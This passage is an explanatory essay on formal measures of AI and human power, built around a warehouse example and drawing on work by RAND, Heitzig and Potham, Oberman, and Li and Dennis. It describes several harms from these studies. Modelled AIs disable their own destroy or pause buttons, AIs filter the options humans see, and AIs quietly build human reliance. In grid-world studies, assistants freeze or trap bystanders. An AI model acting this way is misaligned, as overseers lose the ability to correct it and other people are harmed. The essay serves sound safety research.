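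### Combining formal rules with people's behaviour

Felsenthal and Machover doubted that a measure could include every real influence on voters, and feared that it would describe who gets what instead of who can get what. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms*, answer that a measure can hold everyone else's preferences fixed and vary only those of the agent in question. The outcomes the agent can obtain this way are its menu. A voter who can decide the result has both yes and no on the menu, while any other voter has only one outcome. The multi-agent version of POWER that Stavrianos and Turner proposed does much the same, fixing the other players' strategies and averaging over one player's goals.

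Menus also show how ownership gives power in a market. In the earlier example of three firms with enforced titles, Cedar and Birch could each obtain any of the three assets by trading, while Ash could only keep its lorry. Basteck and Lojkine prove that, in exchanges of this kind, one owner's menu contains another's exactly when the first owner's asset costs at least as much as the second's under all prices that would support the final allocation. They suggest that this is a form of power based on property rather than monopoly.

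They also separate an agent's freedom, meaning its influence on its own outcome, from its power over others. When agents choose in a fixed order, as they do by strength in the jungle, an agent that changes its own choice can switch another's result between at most two assets. When at least four agents each start with one asset and trade, one agent can determine which of all the assets another receives, provided the others have certain preferences. Enforced ownership can therefore give an agent more influence over one particular person than the jungle would, so a score for the AI's own options doesn't show whose outcomes the AI is deciding.

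### RAND's model of decisive groups

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) apply the mathematics of collective choice to AI in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND. Their model is about decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can together settle a choice. They propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, the size of the smallest ones, and whether their members are humans or AIs.

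If any two of the company's three directors can decide how to use the warehouse, each minimal decisive coalition consists of two humans. If the company also requires the AI's approval, each minimal coalition consists of two directors and the AI. The AI's POWER might not change if it could already use the warehouse however it wanted. The coalition model does reflect the change, by showing that the directors can no longer decide without the AI.

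Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people could lose influence. Humans can drop out of decision-making roles, AIs can gain such roles, or AIs can control which options reach the humans. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls the third the most subtle, because people never learn about the options an AI has left out.

A state-based measure can quantify this kind of influence, whereas a voting index would give the AI 0 in all three of the following cases. If the directors choose among the four uses, and each is equally likely from the AI's point of view, the AI's POWER is 0.5. If the AI chooses which two uses to show them, it shows the two that best serve its goal, and the directors pick either with equal probability. The best of four random rewards averages 0.8 and the second best 0.6, so POWER is 0.7. If the AI shows them only one use and they approve it, POWER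 is 0.8.

The coalition model's result depends on how the modeller decides which groups are decisive. Two directors are enough under the company's rules, but the AI's credentials may let it install servers alone, which would make it a decisive coalition of one if the modeller goes by credentials. Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A company could reach that state in practice while its rules still required a vote of the directors.

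They recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. The formal right to decide may be easier to keep than either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people retain formal authority but have permanently lost effective influence. A voting index calculated from that society's rules could still show humans in full control.

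## Measuring what the owner can do with the asset

A modeller can measure the principal's power as well as the AI's, since a score for the AI alone doesn't show whether the company can use its own warehouse. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed such a measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and revised it in 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They intend it as a goal for AI systems to pursue, but a modeller can also use it to compare what the company could do before and after a handover.

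### Counting attainable goals

The measure starts with a list of goals that a person might have, such as "the warehouse holds servers". As with POWER, the person doesn't need to have any of these goals at the moment. The modeller calculates how well the person could attain each one:

capability = 1 if the present state satisfies the goal; otherwise γ × the average capability in the next state

The average uses predictions of what the person would do if they had that goal, and of what other people and the AI would do. If discounting is negligible, the capability is the probability of attaining the goal. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a use of the asset that is certain but takes 30 days to arrange has a capability of 0.74, so slow courts reduce an owner's power under this measure.

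The second step combines the goals into a single figure in bits:

power = log₂ of [the sum, over goals, of capability^ζ]

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, can attain each outcome with probability 1/2. This person also has 1 bit if ζ is 1, but 0 bits if ζ is 2. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. If the present state is not counted, a person who can pick any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and a person who gets one of them at random has −log₂ k. The revised version always counts at least one goal as already satisfied, so the score cannot fall below 0.

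Suppose the warehouse is empty, which satisfies one goal, and the company could attain each of four other uses with probability p. (The measure is for individuals, but Heitzig and Potham note that it could also cover a group with shared goals, so the company can count as one person here.) With ζ at 2 and negligible discounting:

power = log₂(1 + 4p²)

This gives about 2.32 bits if p is 1, 1 bit if p is 0.5 and 0 bits if p is 0. The figures for unrelated assets can be added together. A company with full control of two such warehouses would have 4.64 bits, because it could bring about any of 25 combinations.

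### How enforcement and custom affect the result

The measure's predictions about people can account for law and custom. In the model that Heitzig and Potham sketch, people act partly from habit and partly by weighing their options, and they have beliefs about what others will do. Social norms can shape both habits and beliefs.

Suppose the AI stops following instructions, and the company has to remove it and run the building itself. Bailiffs and locksmiths manage to remove it 9 times in 10 if the company has the deed and 1 time in 10 if it doesn't. Once the AI is removed, the staff have a 50% chance of setting up the use they want. With the deed, p is 0.45 and the company has 0.86 bits of power. Without it, p is 0.05 and the company has 0.01 bits. If the staff were fully trained, the company would have 2.08 bits with the deed and 0.06 without it. The deed therefore adds more than twice as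 much power when the staff are fully trained as when they aren't.

The owner's power also depends on its beliefs. A manager who wrongly thinks the police will ignore the deed won't call them, so a good title may add nothing to the company's power.

People also make mistakes, and the chance of a mistake can grow with the number of options. Suppose each use of the warehouse has its own button, and a manager presses the right one 60% of the time when there are six buttons but only 7% when there are 100. A common model of human error produces these figures, and under that model the company has 1.65 bits with six buttons and 0.57 bits with 100. Standard empowerment would be higher with 100 buttons because it doesn't account for the manager's mistakes.

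### An owner with title who can't run the warehouse

Suppose the company has the deed and every password, but only the AI can run the building. If the AI carries out the company's instructions, p is 1 and the company has 2.32 bits of power. If the AI stops work, p is 0 and the company has no power, even though it still has the deed and every password.

The table compares this arrangement with three others. The AI's POWER comes from the earlier model with four lasting uses, on the assumption that nobody at the company would stop the AI.

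| Who can run the warehouse | AI's POWER | Company's power if the AI obeys | If the AI does nothing | If the AI resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 0.80 | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI and the staff | 0.80 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |
| Only the staff | 0.50 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI deletes its credentials before anyone else has learned to run the building, its POWER falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The company gains nothing, and it loses 2.32 bits if the AI had been following its instructions. The company can also gain power without the AI losing any. If the AI teaches the staff and keeps its own access, the company no longer depends on the AI's help, although the AI could still lock everyone out.

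A company that can't run its warehouse may still be able to sell it, because it holds the deed. If a buyer would take the warehouse as it stands, the sale is one more goal that the company can attain with certainty, so its power is 1 bit even if the AI has stopped work.

### Assumptions about the AI's behaviour

Much of the company's score therefore depends on a prediction about the AI. In the 2025 version of the measure, people choose cautiously, as though the AI will take the worst action it hasn't bindingly ruled out, but the final score uses what the AI would really do. The caution gives the AI a reason to make commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. Heitzig and Potham admit that the caution isn't meant to be realistic.

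Commitments can make a large difference. Suppose the AI gives the manager four buttons, one for each use, but doesn't label them. The manager has to press one at random, so each goal has a probability of 1/4 and the company has 0.32 bits of power. If the AI labels the buttons and keeps its word, the company has 2.32 bits. The 2-bit difference measures the problem of the unexplained remote control in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*.

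The post also suggests a test that could help estimate p, in which an evaluator sends an AI's overseers some decisions they should reject and counts how many they approve. A commenter replies that oversight can also fail when an organisation notices a problem but responds slowly, or doesn't respond because it fears liability. Either would lower the company's chance of getting its building back, even if it holds the deed.

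*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) considers an AI that can only give advice, and assumes the worst about its behaviour instead of trying to predict it. The paper defines the person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the AI says, and the AI's power as how far its messages could move events away from what the person would otherwise have done. Oberman argues that the two need separate definitions because people need to know what they can still secure, while the question about the AI is how much of a threat it could be.

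In Oberman's model, a person follows the advice in a fraction ε of cases, and this fraction can grow:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

η is how strongly the AI's message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose a warehouse manager starts by ignoring the AI, η is 0.1 a day and reliance never fades. After ten days, the manager follows the advice 65% of the time and can guarantee a chosen use with a probability of only 0.35. When p is 0.35, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives 0.57 bits instead of 2.32, even though the company still has the deed and the staff still know how to run the building.

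A message can build reliance even if it recommends exactly what the manager already planned to do, so someone checking each recommendation for bad advice would find nothing wrong. In one of Oberman's examples, an AI rewarded for approval does best by just answering questions in a fifteen-round session, but by building reliance in a sixteen-round session.

For a single decision in this model, the AI can gain at most what the manager loses, because the manager keeps any decision the AI doesn't steer. A warehouse, however, can end up with nobody able to run it.

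### Training AI systems to empower people

Heitzig and Potham tested their measure in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from most of the squares they might want to reach. The AI wasn't told which square the person wanted. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Researchers have also trained language models in a similar way, using empowerment rather than Heitzig and Potham's formula. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes coding assistants that learn to leave important decisions to the programmer. These assistants raised a simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a conventionally fine-tuned assistant, and the project also included a study with 18 people. This is good evidence that the approach can produce useful assistants, but it measures success with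 the assistant present, and an owner also needs to know what would happen if the assistant stopped helping.

Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI trained on their measure might gain more power than the people it helps. For example, if the AI shares its research findings, some may be useful only to the AI because nobody else can understand them. They add that it is debatable whether this is a problem if people's power is rising too. In the warehouse example, this risk is a reason to keep calculating the AI's power even when the company's is rising.

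The AI might also resist being destroyed. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Each button gives a person an extra choice, but pressing the destroy button ends the AI's help for good. For most settings of the model, the AI disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It may also disable the pause button if it expects people to pause it often or if they rely heavily on its help. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI running and 90 without it. The AI then leaves the pause button working only if the chance of a pause at each opportunity is below about 1 in 11.

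This is a problem for an owner who can't run the warehouse without the AI. The more the company's power depends on the AI, the stronger the AI's reason to prevent a pause.

As one remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as though it might break down or start working against people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the warehouse AI breaks down for good. If nobody else can run the building, p is 0.9 and the company has 2.08 bits of power, compared with 2.32 bits if the AI has trained the staff. This gives the AI a reason to train them that it wouldn't have if it expected to be there forever. Heitzig and Potham also call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach, partly because an AI could come to rely on a flattering but inaccurate model of how people behave.

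### People who don't own the asset

An AI can increase its principal's power at other people's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the grid-world study mentioned earlier, examines this problem with three agents on a five-by-five grid: a user, an assistant that helps the user, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each try to reach goal squares, and boxes can block their way.

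The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four types of assistant. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment, meaning the information that the user's actions carry into later states, and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. An assistant counted as disempowering the bystander if it left the bystander with less effective empowerment than an assistant moving at random would have.

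| What the assistant could do | Layouts with disempowerment, user's empowerment as objective | Layouts with disempowerment, user's goal as objective |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a statistically significant difference only for the two assistants that could move any box. Yang and colleagues think the assistant helping with the user's goal froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment calculation already assumed the bystander would move at random, which gave the other assistant less reason to freeze the bystander.

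Assistants also harmed the bystander in less direct ways. Some ended up standing on the bystander's goal square, and others built a narrow passage and stood in it. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed that corner.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts in which the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The worlds are tiny, and empowerment is estimated only three steps ahead, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants would cause this kind of harm. The results do show that the harm can occur without a hostile objective.

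The warehouse AI could affect a neighbour in the same way by letting lorries queue across a shared lane. Suppose the neighbour owns a bakery with four possible uses, each needing deliveries. If the queue cuts each use's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5, the bakery owner's power falls from 2.08 bits to 1. Neither building has changed owner, and the logistics company may be better off.

Heitzig and Potham deal with such conflicts by combining everyone's power in a way that gives priority to those with the least. On one setting of their formula, taking a person from 1 bit of power to 0 outweighs any gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit. That protects the bakery owner's last choice even if the logistics company has much more to gain. They left the study of how people affect one another's power to later work.

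### How much damage the AI could do

A company can have a high score because its AI is helpful, and still be badly exposed if the AI fails. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure this exposure directly. They define one agent's power over another as the damage it could do by acting against the other for a single step:

power of j over i = [i's expected return if everyone acts as usual] − [i's expected return if j takes the worst action for i once]

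Suppose the warehouse earns the company $10,000 a day, and the worst thing the AI could do in one step is delete the control software. If repairs take 30 days, the AI's power over the company is $300,000. If the company keeps a backup and trained staff who can restart the warehouse in two days, the AI's power is $20,000. The AI may have the same range of options in both cases.

Legal title lowers this figure only if it speeds up the recovery or prevents the damage. A court might let the company back into the building in a day, but the forklifts still wouldn't run. The company might be able to claim compensation from the AI's developer, which would reduce the loss if the developer paid.

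Oddly, the measure assigns another agent no power over you if everything that agent could do would harm you equally, because its choice makes no difference. An AI that costs the company $1,000 a day whatever it does would score 0.

Li and Dennis subtract this power, multiplied by a constant λ, from the agent's reward for its task. In their simplest game, a player chooses between a safe 2 points and 3 points that the other player could reduce to 0. The risky option is worth 3 − 3λ after this penalty, so the player prefers the safe one if λ is above 1/3. A company faces a similar choice between running everything through the AI and paying for a manual system that it may never need.

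Like the foraging simulations described earlier, which date from the same period, the paper's experiments used agents trained from scratch. Two agents cooked soup in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. They could use a shared pot in the middle or walk further to private ones. The shared pot was quicker, but either agent could ruin the other's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. With λ at 0.25, one of Li and Dennis's training methods reduced the total power over the first agent from 217.1 to 86.0, while the average task reward fell from 104.9 to 94.4.

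In another version, the wrong mixture caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. Agents trained only on the task earned a task reward of 104.7 but left the first agent exposed to an average loss of about 140,000 points, summed over the game. Training with the same method and a λ of 0.0001 cut the task reward by about a tenth, to 94.2, and the exposure by more than 99%, to about 138.

*Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (2024) later applied the same idea to agents that communicate. The definition still covers only one harmful step at a time, and Li and Dennis left longer sequences to future work. An AI that let the warehouse's backups expire over several months before deleting the software could do far more damage than any single step would. The company could limit that damage by testing its backups and occasionally having the staff run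 the building without the AI.
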